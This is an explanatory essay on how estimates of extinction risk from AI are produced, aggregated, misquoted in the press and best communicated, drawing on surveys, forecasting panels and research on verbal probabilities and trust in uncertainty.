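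Listeners can also take 50% as a weaker claim than the speaker intends. Because "fifty-fifty" is an everyday way to say "who knows?", some will assume that a researcher has no opinion when she has studied the question for years and really thinks humanity's survival is a coin toss. They may then substitute a much lower estimate of the risk. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, found the fifty-fifty blip among 1,202 people interpreting probabilities given by others. The blip was smaller for numbers than for words. That is some reason to expect that fewer listeners will mistake "50%" for having no opinion than "fifty-fifty", though the study did not compare those two expressions.

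So the speaker may mislead two people in the same audience in opposite ways. One believes that scientists have calculated the risk, and the other that they know nothing about it. Speaking more emphatically would correct the second person but reinforce the first person's mistake, and stressing the uncertainty would do the reverse.

A figure of 10% is much less likely than 50% to sound like an admission of ignorance, because nobody says "ten-ninety" to mean that they have no idea. It is therefore more likely to sound like the result of an analysis. Hubinger's "more than 10%" for extinction within a decade seems to have a basis, and a listener who would have suspected that 50% was a guess may not think to ask. But people also guess in tens. Many of the empty answers that Gouret found outside the 50s were multiples of ten, and the teenagers' median estimate of 10% for a risk below 0.1% can hardly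 have been calculated. The follow-up question from the Health and Retirement Study would be just as useful after a 10% as after a 50%, but its interviewers ask it only when people say 50.

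## Where estimates of extinction risk come from and how they change in retelling

Hubinger gave his "more than 10%" as a personal view, and most people who publish a p(doom) do the same. The term is informal. According to the Canadian newspaper L'Express, a programmer in Boston probably coined it in 2009, and Yudkowsky later popularised it.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists eleven named estimates, which range from below 0.01% (the computer scientist Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). The list mixes answers to different questions, so its range doesn't cleanly measure disagreement. It gives 46% for Christiano, for example, but that was his figure for an irreversibly worse future, not for extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei and Bengio more fully, and neither quotation mentions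 extinction. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) adds estimates from two more AI researchers, Geoffrey Irving and Marcus Williams.

| Person | Figure | Event | Time limit | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 10–25% | Something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation | None | None |
| Bengio | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None | None |
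| Christiano | 46% | Humanity irreversibly worsens its future | 10 years after powerful AI | Companies build powerful AI |
| Irving | About 50% | Extinction | None | None |
| Williams | 70% | Extinction | 3 years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Hubinger | More than 10% | Extinction | 10 years | None |

Hubinger's estimate is the only one in the table that gives an unconditional probability of extinction by a stated date, so it is unusually clear for a p(doom). Others have little confidence in their own numbers. The economist Tim Harford reports that Hinton recently told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Hinton's figure as 10–20%, without that caveat.

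### Surveys of AI researchers

Even a survey of thousands of people is a collection of these judgements. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, half the researchers put the risk at 5% or more, but the wording of the question affected the answers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, each respondent was randomly given one of three versions. The first asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The second counted only disasters caused by people's inability to control AI systems, and the third counted only disasters within the next 100 years.

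The median answer to the general version was 5%, but one of the narrower versions had a median of 10%. These medians can't describe one consistent belief, because a narrower event is never more probable than the broader event that includes it. Different people answered each version, so no one contradicted themselves. People also tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. Still, the wording mattered enough to turn a minority into a majority. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which presents the survey's results, reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question.

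The format of the answer may matter far more than that. In a 2023 study by the economist Ezra Karger and colleagues, one group first read examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those given by people who answered in percentages. AI Impacts replies that, to its knowledge, researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who really meant one in a million would sooner enter 0% or 1% than 5%. That is a good argument against the idea that respondents meant a tiny number and typed a larger one, but it doesn't rule out that many people have no settled estimate and give whatever number the format suggests.

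AI Impacts also answers the suspicion that worried researchers were more likely to take part. Its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 5%, the same as everyone else. So enthusiasts for the subject didn't produce the result. The matching medians also mean that people who had barely considered the question gave much the same answer as those who had studied it. The 5% is good evidence that worry is widespread among AI researchers, but they may not know anything about the risk that an outsider couldn't work out.

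The question also combines extinction with disempowerment, and AI Impacts acknowledges that it can't tell how much of the probability applies to each. Some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind, so the share for literal extinction may be low. Reporting that researchers see "a 5% chance of extinction" therefore overstates what they said.

For the December 2024 survey, the commentator Richard Hanania reports quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25%, meaning that a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less, half gave 10% or less, and a quarter gave 25% or more. The 2023 survey produced medians of both 5% and 10% for different versions of the question, so the two years can be compared only on the same version. Without that match, the 2024 median doesn't show that the estimate doubled from 5% in a year.

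### What a median hides

A median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, so it doesn't show how far the others are from it. Suppose five researchers put the chance of extinction at 0.01%, 1%, 10%, 25% and 99%. Their median is 10%. If the most worried researcher changed her answer from 99% to 26%, the median would still be 10%, even though nobody in the group would still expect humanity to die out.

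Other ways of combining the same five answers give quite different results:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean of the five probabilities | 27% |
| Median | 10% |
| Convert to odds, take the geometric mean, convert back | 7.6% |

The mean is the natural choice for someone who thinks exactly one of the five is right but has no idea which. It is also very sensitive to a few extreme answers, which may come from the people who thought least carefully. The geometric mean of the odds gives much more influence to the researcher who said 0.01%. None of these methods is simply correct, so anyone who publishes a single figure for "what experts think" has to choose one, and that choice can make the figure several times larger or smaller.

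The median and mean also differ widely in the real data. For the general question in the 2023 survey, Kestin and Soares give a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among 1,321 researchers. A campaigner could quote the mean and a sceptic the median, and both would be accurate.

Hanania concluded that the field can't agree on anything. He described a chart of answers from 2022 that were spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 100%, so about as many experts were between 0.1% and 1% as between 10% and 100%. Researchers do disagree with each other, but many are also uncertain themselves. In the 2023 survey, 68% of researchers thought that good outcomes from AI as capable as people were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

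The difference between estimates matters less for some decisions than for others. One of Hanania's readers argued that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same response. That is true if a precaution would fully prevent the loss and its burden is 1% of that loss, because it is then worth taking at either probability. If the burden is 10% of the loss, it is worth taking only at 17%. Another reader pointed out that some forecasters who give low odds presumably assume that governments will regulate AI, in which case their forecasts can't be used to argue against regulation.

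### Forecasting panels and AI forecasters

Forecasting panels try to improve on surveys by defining the event and the deadline more precisely. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, consults both specialists and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on shorter-range questions. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) describes the institute's late-2022 exercise, which involved 169 people. Experts on existential risk in general gave the highest median estimate of any group, a 4.75% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Individual answers in nearly every group ranged from 0% to about 75%, so defining the question better did not eliminate the disagreement.

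The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress, so readers can use the one that matches their own view of the pace. It defines a catastrophe as AI leading to the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. The median expert put the chance of this by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. For slow progress, the estimate rises to 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100.

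Karger, who also works on these forecasts, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that collecting them regularly would at least show how beliefs about extinction risk change. Economists have tracked inflation expectations since the 1960s by surveying forecasters. A regular series on extinction risk would be useful even if the estimates were badly wrong, provided that the panel and the questions stayed the same.

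Even a careful panel can produce a figure that is easy to misread. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in a Delphi study, in which participants answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. All but three had worked on AI risk for at least two years. For 18 of 24 kinds of risk, they estimated a more than 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if nothing changed. But the definition of catastrophe included either more than a million deaths or a financial loss above $100 billion, so a severe enough computer failure could qualify without killing anyone.

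AI systems now make such forecasts too. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for scoring experts' predictions. Its AI forecasters estimate the chance of a range of disasters caused by AI, from the loss of £1 billion or 1,000 lives to the loss of 10% of the world's population. They give the largest of these a chance of less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050, compared with 8.5% by 2050 for a catastrophe from any cause.

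This directly conflicts with Hubinger's estimate. If AI kills everyone by 2036, it will also have killed at least 10% of people by 2050, so a forecaster who puts the chance of the 2050 outcome below 5% must also put the chance of extinction by 2036 below 5%. Hubinger's figure is more than twice that limit.

Estimates from AI models differ across projects, though. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models from 33 developers gave answers of about 10% to AI Impacts' question. That question has no deadline and includes disempowerment, which may explain part of the difference. The number of models adds little evidence, because they learned from much of the same text, presumably including the human estimates they seem to confirm.

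### The argument against using the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most developed case against these figures in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They reissued it in 2026 and wrote in a preface that the estimates had become no more rigorous since.

They start by saying that a probability has no authority of its own. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for the evidence. They argue that a forecaster can convince a sceptic only by counting past cases, deducing the figure from a theory, or offering a subjective estimate that the sceptic has reason to trust. They think all three methods fail for extinction by AI.

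An insurer estimates a driver's risk by counting past cases. Its answer may vary by perhaps 20% depending on which drivers it uses for comparison, but that is good enough to set a premium. Political events are harder to estimate this way. Tetlock has argued that even a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent, belonged to broader classes such as failed negotiations or withdrawals from international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but they consider extinction by AI far more unusual than the events Tetlock considers. Forecasters have tried comparing it with the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these comparisons helps much with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone can build a superintelligence and whether people would lose control of it.

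With a good enough theory, people can estimate a probability without past cases. In one of Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes can put the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon. Scientists can estimate the risk of a large asteroid impact from a mixture of theory and observation because an impact involves a purely physical system. Nobody has a comparable theory of how future AI systems, the companies that build them and the governments that regulate them will behave.

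That leaves the forecaster's own judgement. Shendruk quotes Narayanan and Kapoor as saying that forecasters have no special knowledge that would make their hunches "more credible than yours or ours or anyone else's". Nobody can score these hunches the way they score rain forecasts, because the event is rare or has never happened. A forecaster who puts the risk of extinction by 2036 at 10% gives survival a 90% chance, while one who says 1% gives it a 99% chance. The likelihood ratio is only 1.1, so ten years of survival would barely favour the more optimistic forecaster. Extinction would favour the pessimist by 10 to 1, but no one would be alive to use that evidence.

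Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main effect of p(doom) is to "launder vague intuitions and fears through a facade of quantification". They direct this warning at the people who receive the numbers, above all policymakers, who have to justify their decisions to the public. They don't accuse forecasters of meaning to mislead or ask safety advocates to stop using probabilities. They approve of numerical forecasts in general, and Narayanan advises one of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panels.

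Others do want researchers to stop giving numbers. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the software engineer Jake Gold (2026) called it "wildly irresponsible" to publish a figure such as Hubinger's without evidence. He argued that a percentage implies both expertise and evidence, and that researchers can explain how things might go wrong without one. He also pointed out that Hubinger only left university in 2019, but this doesn't strengthen his case, because if nobody has a track record in predicting extinctions, an older researcher would be no better qualified.

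Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and thinks that averaging many hunches produces another hunch. But she also remarks that religions have predicted the end for thousands of years and have always been wrong. That is an estimate from a reference class, though she says no reference class exists. It is also a poor estimate, since nobody could have survived to record a correct prediction.

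### Replies to the argument

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument counts against low estimates as much as high ones. If no past cases, theory or record can support Hubinger's 10%, none can support LeCun's 0.01% either. A critic who cites their argument and then calls the risk negligible is making an estimate with the same weaknesses.

Refusing to give a number also hides what a researcher believes. If she privately thinks the chance is 10% but says only that she is "concerned", she will still act on the 10%, and nobody can challenge her on it. Brown reports that Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected to the extinction story because a scientific claim has to be falsifiable. By that standard a vague warning is worse than a number with a date, because survival to 2036 would be weak evidence against "more than 10% within the next decade", while no event could count against "AI may kill everyone".

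Valentine offers "a small but serious chance" as one substitute for 20%, but the phrase would rest on the same theoretical arguments and laboratory tests as the number. His objection that an expert's percentage implies a well-understood procedure still holds, because the phrase implies this less strongly. The number may therefore be more misleading than the phrase, even if both are equally well founded.

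To keep listeners from reading too much into an estimate, Valentine suggests saying that there are no good models, that researchers disagree about the background assumptions, and that the speaker would say 20% if forced to choose. He thinks this works, but that people who quote the speaker usually drop the caveats. The speaker could instead cite a survey median, which would be accurate but wouldn't show what the speaker believes.

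The most practical reply is that decisions imply probabilities whether or not anyone states them. If a government rejects a $10 billion measure that would certainly prevent a $10 trillion loss, and it weighs only costs and expected losses, it is treating the chance of that loss as below 0.1%. AI Impacts argues more generally that rushing a technology and regulating it both rely on guesses about the future, and it prefers the guesses of many fairly well-informed people to the unacknowledged guesses of whoever makes the decision. But officials also reject measures because they are unpopular, unlawful or unlikely to work, so inferring a belief about extinction from a decision not to act is risky.

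AI Impacts calls its own figures rough estimates and says that studying the problem urgently is often a better response than acting on the exact numbers. It thinks the survey was worth doing partly because people had often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried, and even rough estimates are enough to disprove that. So the two sides largely agree about how unreliable the figures are, but disagree about whether an official who has nothing better should use them.

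The Automatic AI Risks Outlook offers a partial way to score forecasts, because smaller disasters are common enough to check. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 50 unrelated accidents a 10% chance and another gives each a 1% chance. The chance that none of them happens is about 0.5% if the first forecaster is right and about 61% if the second is. A few years of records could therefore show who was closer. But skill at predicting losses of £1 billion may not extend to predicting extinction, especially if the danger comes from a kind of system that doesn't exist yet.

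### How Hubinger's figure changed

An estimate can become less informative when it is retold. According to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, Hubinger began a post on X with "Jacob is correct here". He then wrote that "we" earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger gave a lower bound (more than 10%) and a deadline (about September 2036), and said the figure was his personal judgement. Coxon had given no probability and had set a different deadline, "by the end of the decade".

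CBS News and Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* kept all four parts of Hubinger's estimate, and Financial Express added that the figure was not Anthropic's official position. Other outlets omitted parts of it, often in the headline or summary of an article that reported it correctly. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, omitted the most. Other altered versions appear in Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* and Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*.

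| Where | Wording | What it lost or changed |
|---|---|---|
| CBS News, first sentence | He "believes" the chance is more than 10% within the next decade | Nothing |
| Tom's Hardware, first sentence | He warned "there is a more than 10% chance" within the next decade | Personal judgement |
| Maxwell, headline | A researcher says "there's 10% chance" within 10 years | Inequality, personal judgement |
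| Maxwell, summary | "a 10% chance" in the future "without proper safeguards" | Inequality, date, personal judgement; gained a condition |
| Los Angeles Times, summary | Researchers estimate more than 10% "this decade" | Speaker (one became several), date |
| Shendruk, main text | "greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030" | Date, personal judgement |
| L'Express, main text | Coxon was convinced that the chance was 10% within 10 years | Speaker, inequality |
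| Chen, headline | "10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon" | Speaker, inequality, date, personal judgement |
| Outlook India, main text | More than 10% chance of AI "killing humans" | Event ("all" disappeared) |
| Eastern Eye, headline | Companies "knowing" that AI could kill all humans within the next decade | Speaker, probability, personal judgement |

The most likely explanation for "by 2030" is that writers combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline. Shendruk's essay, which is about how little such numbers mean, quotes Hubinger's post correctly and then changes the date a few lines later. The earlier date makes the warning more alarming because it more than doubles the implied yearly risk.

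Other changes made it weaker. Hubinger's "more than 10%" could mean 11% or 60%, but a plain 10% is just below any figure it could mean. The condition in Maxwell's summary weakens it further. If there is a 10% chance of extinction without proper safeguards, an even chance that companies will have them, and no risk if they do, the overall chance is 5%. Hubinger's post gave more than 10% overall. Reporters shortened the original, which sometimes made it more frightening and sometimes less.

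Naming Coxon as the source changes how a reader should weigh the figure, even if the number is the same. A reader who would discount an estimate from a departing critic might take it more seriously from an employee who could lose their job. The word "knowing" in Eastern Eye's headline is more misleading, because it presents one employee's uncertain belief as a fact that companies have established, though the article itself gives Hubinger's estimate correctly.

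Hubinger's wording made some of these mistakes easier. He switched from "we" to "I" between sentences, so it isn't surprising that a summary attributed his figure to several researchers. He wrote that AI "could" kill everyone and then gave a probability for "it", which most readers took to mean the chance that AI will do so. "The next decade" can mean the 2030s rather than the next ten years. He would have been harder to misquote if he had written, "I think there is a more than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone by September 2036."

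The need for brevity doesn't excuse all of the missing qualifiers. CBS News included every one in a single 34-word sentence. The Tom's Hardware headline included "more than", "in the next 10 years" and the attribution to an Anthropic safety researcher, and omitted only that this was his personal estimate.

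## Choosing between words, numbers and ranges

Hubinger could have kept reporters from misquoting his number by calling extinction "unlikely" or "a real possibility" instead. David Budescu, a psychologist at Fordham University, writes in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (2016) that most people prefer to describe uncertainty in words, because words feel natural and an exact figure can suggest more precision than the speaker has. But listeners disagree about what the words mean and seldom notice that they do, which Budescu calls "an illusion of communication".

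### How readers interpret "likely" and "very unlikely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, tried to avoid this problem by giving each term a fixed range of probabilities. For example, "unlikely" means below 33% and "very likely" means above 90%. Budescu and his colleagues collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages to find out whether the public reads the terms this way. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each was meant to convey. One group could consult the panel's conversion table, while the other saw the range inside the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

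| Term | Intended meaning | Correct readings with a separate table | Correct readings with the range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | Above 90% | 19% | 37% |

On average, the share of correct readings rose from 27% to 40%, and FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* gives the same figures. In every sample, people took the terms to be closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. If the public reads warnings about AI in the same way, readers will often think a company that writes "very unlikely" to mean 3% means more than 10%, and a campaigner who says "very likely" to mean 95% will sound less sure than she is. Some of this shift toward 50% occurs because the scale ends at 0% and 100%, so a reader can overestimate a claim of 95% by at most 5 points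 but underestimate it by up to 95.

Even with the range in front of them, most people gave an estimate outside it. Some may have answered with their own view of the climate, and one of the researchers said that people's opinions influenced their interpretations. No wording can prevent that. But the first group's table contained the same definitions and helped much less. *Verbal Probabilities* (2019), a study of the terms that American intelligence agencies use, also notes that readers often ignore such guidelines. A speaker who wants people to use the number should therefore put it in the sentence itself.

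Translation adds to the confusion. *Lost in translation* compared how British and Chinese readers interpreted the IPCC's probability terms. The Chinese readers' interpretations were much further from the official meanings and varied more from person to person. In Budescu's study, adding the numbers made interpretations more similar across languages.

Budescu also wanted the IPCC to redefine its terms to match ordinary usage. When his team used cut-offs based on what Americans mean by the words, about 40% of British and Australian interpretations were correct, compared with 26% under the official definitions. Part of that gain probably comes from making the extreme categories wider. If "very likely" began at 80%, more readers would interpret it correctly, but they would learn less from it.

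Verma, Howgego and Padma reported that IPCC authors disagreed about whether to change anything. Shreekant Gupta, who coordinated a chapter on risk and uncertainty, thought the panel should consider the study carefully. N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft a summary for policymakers, saw no need for change. He argued that officials from 195 countries had understood the descriptions and that none had seriously objected. The lack of objections is weak evidence that they understood, since someone who misunderstands a familiar word has no reason to object to it.

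### "Unlikely" and "a small probability"

Two phrases can convey the same probability and still leave different impressions. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues ran eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one experiment, 802 British adults each read one of four wordings of the same IPCC projection about global warming reaching 3 °C. They estimated how many scientists out of 100 would agree with the projection and said whether it made them think of the warming happening or not happening.

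| Wording | Scientists thought to agree, out of 100 | Readers who thought of it happening |
|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely that warming will reach 3 °C | 42 | 34% |
| It is likely that warming will not reach 3 °C | 40 | 39% |
| There is a small probability that it will | 59 | 75% |
| There is a 10–33% probability that it will | 62 | 79% |

The researchers think "unlikely" suggests a dispute because people often use it to contradict someone who has overestimated a probability. It also suggests something far-fetched. When another group had to say which rise in sea level "unlikely" described, 60% chose one that no climate model had produced. Only 11% did so when the phrase was "a small possibility".

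All the participants lived in the UK. In the experiment with four versions, the wordings didn't differ in how much concern they caused. The effect on perceived agreement also shrank or disappeared when a forecast went beyond what people already expected, so someone who finds extinction by AI absurd may react the same way to either phrase.

Juanchich and colleagues recommend the phrase "a small probability" for outcomes that scientific evidence supports. That advice suits climate science, where most experts agree, better than it suits AI. An executive who calls extinction "unlikely" and a campaigner who says there is "a small probability" of it may both mean 15%. The executive's wording may lead readers to dismiss the risk, while the campaigner's may lead them to think, wrongly, that researchers agree about it. A number alone may also give that false impression, because readers of the 10–33%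 version assumed the most agreement of all. Anyone who gives a figure for extinction should therefore also say that researchers disagree.

### Whether admitting uncertainty lowers trust

Many speakers leave out their doubts because they expect to lose trust by admitting them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In the first, 1,122 people read a statistic from an official report, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK (1,484,000). Some saw the figure alone. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone rated their trust from 1 to 7.

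| Version | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure with a sentence about uncertainty | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The sentence lowered trust in the number substantially, while the effect of the range was small enough to be due to chance. The two versions differ in content as well as format, because the range shows how wrong the figure might be and "somewhat higher or lower" leaves readers to imagine it. The smaller fall in trust in the writers did not recur when the team repeated the test. In the last experiment, visitors to the BBC News website read that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, with or without a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. The range made the figure seem less certain but did not reduce trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist.

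Doubling or halving the width of the range made little difference to how uncertain people thought a number was. A speaker therefore loses little by admitting a wide range, but listeners may not grasp how wide it is. If someone puts the chance of extinction between 1% and 90%, people should trust any single figure less than if the range were 8% to 12%. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that many will need help to see this.

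These experiments concerned measurable facts. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) then tested forecasts in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, they told some of 2,309 British adults that about 591 people a day would die in the coming week, and showed some of them a range of 371 to 1,081 as well. The range did not lower trust in the forecast or in the people who made it, but a vague sentence about uncertainty lowered trust in the number. In a companion study of 10,519 people in 12 countries, adding a range to a hospital statistic slightly lowered trust in the statistic but not in its source. However, a forecast of deaths one week ahead is based on far more data than a forecast of extinction.

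Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) combined 28 experiments in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. The effect was null in 23 of the experiments. Most of the communicators were fictitious, so the result may not hold for a company or campaigner people already have strong opinions about.

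An average near zero can also hide opposite reactions. A review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, describes studies of environmental health risks in which 25–49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Prior beliefs may explain some of the variation. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) hypothesized that people trust a hedged statement less when the evidence fits what they already believe. If that holds for AI, people who already agree with a researcher will trust her warning less when she hedges it.

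Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility, while reporting that experts disagree slightly lowered it. A speaker who mentions that experts disagree about the risk of extinction should expect to lose a little credibility, which may explain why some leave the disagreement out.

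It also matters who raises the doubt. Torres Vera, in *Hitting the brakes on the hype train*, summarises a 2022 study by Chelsea Ratcliff and Rebekah Wicke, in which researchers who disclosed the uncertainty of their own work seemed more objective. When other scientists pointed out the uncertainty, readers trusted the study less. Hubinger's critics raised most of the public doubts about his figure, and on this evidence he would have done better to raise more of them himself.

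Admitting uncertainty may limit the loss of trust if the evidence later changes. In *When evidence changes*, by Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 800 people read a fictitious statement from a health authority that a new vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle, with or without an admission of uncertainty. When the finding then changed, the authority lost less trust if it had admitted the uncertainty at the start, according to Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), which interviewed Charlotte Dries about the result.

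### Separate statements of probability and confidence

A range around a statistic shows how far off the figure might be, but not how good the evidence is. Ten researchers who learned the same arguments from the same book might all put the chance of extinction between 9% and 11%, and that narrow range would rest on very little evidence.

The IPCC asks its authors to judge confidence and probability separately. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. They state probability in terms such as "likely", generally only when their confidence is high.

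Probability and confidence can vary independently. Astronomers can say with high confidence that a large asteroid is very unlikely to hit the Earth this century, because they have found and tracked most of the large ones nearby. Someone might also call extinction by AI very unlikely, but with low confidence. New evidence could change the second estimate much more, so a government has more reason to pay for research on AI, even if the two probabilities are the same.

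By the IPCC's standards, researchers would have to state low confidence in any estimate of extinction from AI, since the evidence is limited and experts disagree. They would then normally give no probability. But leaving out what is poorly understood can mislead readers. The IPCC's 2007 report projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range left out any future acceleration of ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because scientists couldn't yet model it well. The report mentioned the omission, but an engineer planning a sea wall could easily have taken 59 centimetres as the worst case.

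The panel handled this better in 2021, when it gave a likely range and added that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions, a statement it marked as low confidence. The engineer then knows what size of disaster to consider. The same wording would be less useful for AI, because the size of the disaster is already clear and "cannot be ruled out", like "may", doesn't indicate how probable it is. An official needs at least a rough figure, with the low confidence stated next to it.

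It is unclear how listeners would interpret such a double statement. Some may hear "low confidence" as "probably false". *effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* notes that researchers know much less about the effects of disclosing this deeper kind of uncertainty than about the effects of ranges.

### Why speakers shade their estimates

The climate scientist James Hansen thought the 2007 sea-level figures reflected what he called scientific reticence. In a paper that year, he recalled a court case in which a lawyer for car makers asked him to name a glaciologist who agreed that the sea could rise by more than a metre in a century. He couldn't immediately name one, although he had sensed deep concern about the ice sheets in private conversations with glaciologists. He also recalled that after John Mercer warned in 1978 that the West Antarctic ice sheet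 might collapse, scientists who called Mercer alarmist seemed to gain authority by doing so.

In 2013 the historian Keynyn Brysse and three colleagues named the tendency "erring on the side of least drama". They compared earlier climate predictions with what had happened since and found that scientists had more often been too cautious than too alarming. They put this down to professional norms of restraint and scepticism, which a dramatic claim can seem to violate even when the evidence supports it.

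People at AI companies may underclaim in the same way. Coxon claimed that some of his colleagues spoke carefully to the press but admitted their fear in private. But norms differ among AI researchers. In some circles a high p(doom) is ordinary, and a researcher there may feel more awkward saying 1% than 30%.

Campaigners worry instead that nobody will listen. Trippenbach and colleagues report that Americans and Europeans rank AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem, and that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite years of famous warnings. A campaigner who sees this may be tempted to state a 10% risk as 50%, though that would probably not help much. Trippenbach and colleagues think people turn away because they avoid thoughts of death and have never experienced anything like an AI takeover, and a bigger number changes neither. Their evidence explains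 why a campaigner might overclaim, but it doesn't show that any do.

Shading a figure can also lead other people to shade theirs. Suppose listeners halve every figure they hear. A campaigner who believes the risk is 20% can say 40%, and her listeners will arrive at 20%. But a candid researcher who says 20% will leave them at 10%, so she has a reason to inflate her figure too. Once she does, listeners who notice will discount everyone more heavily.

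The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described this pull in a 1989 interview with Discover magazine. He said that scientists who want public support feel they have to offer scary scenarios and say little about their doubts, and that each must decide "what the right balance is between being effective and being honest". His critics have quoted that line ever since as a confession, often leaving out the next sentence, in which he said he hoped the balance meant being both.

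### Honesty and what the audience needs

A campaigner who thinks the risk is 20% may say 40% so that her listeners will believe 20%. She is overclaiming, but they may end up with a more accurate idea of her view than if she had told the truth. Whether that excuses her depends on what a speaker owes an audience, which philosophers disagree about.

The political scientists Robert Keohane and Melissa Lane and the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer took up the question in 2014, using the 2007 sea-level figures as their main case. They set out five principles for scientists: honesty, precision, relevance to the audience, openness about how they reached a conclusion, and a statement of how uncertain it is. Some of these can give way to others. For example, the range of 18 to 59 centimetres was precise, but it left out what a coastal planner most needed to know, and a vaguer statement that covered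 the ice sheets would have been more useful. On their view, honesty cannot give way, so a scientist may choose which true things to tell an audience but may not say 40% when she believes 20%.

Stephen John, a philosopher at Cambridge, argued in 2018 against treating transparency, openness, sincerity and honesty as general rules for communicating science. He points out that most people misunderstand how science works. They may think, for instance, that good scientists never argue about how to present a graph. When hackers published private emails between climate scientists in 2009, readers with this misunderstanding mistook ordinary scientific behaviour for misconduct and lost trust in correct conclusions, so more openness made their beliefs less accurate. John also doubts that scientists should report what they sincerely believe, since the public relies on them for claims that meet the standards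 of their field, regardless of what individual scientists think.

In the experiments on trust, people who saw a numerical range didn't generally turn against its source, so fear of a backlash is a poor reason to hide one. But participants in those experiments learned how uncertain a number was, while John's example is about telling people how scientists behave, which could well have a different effect.

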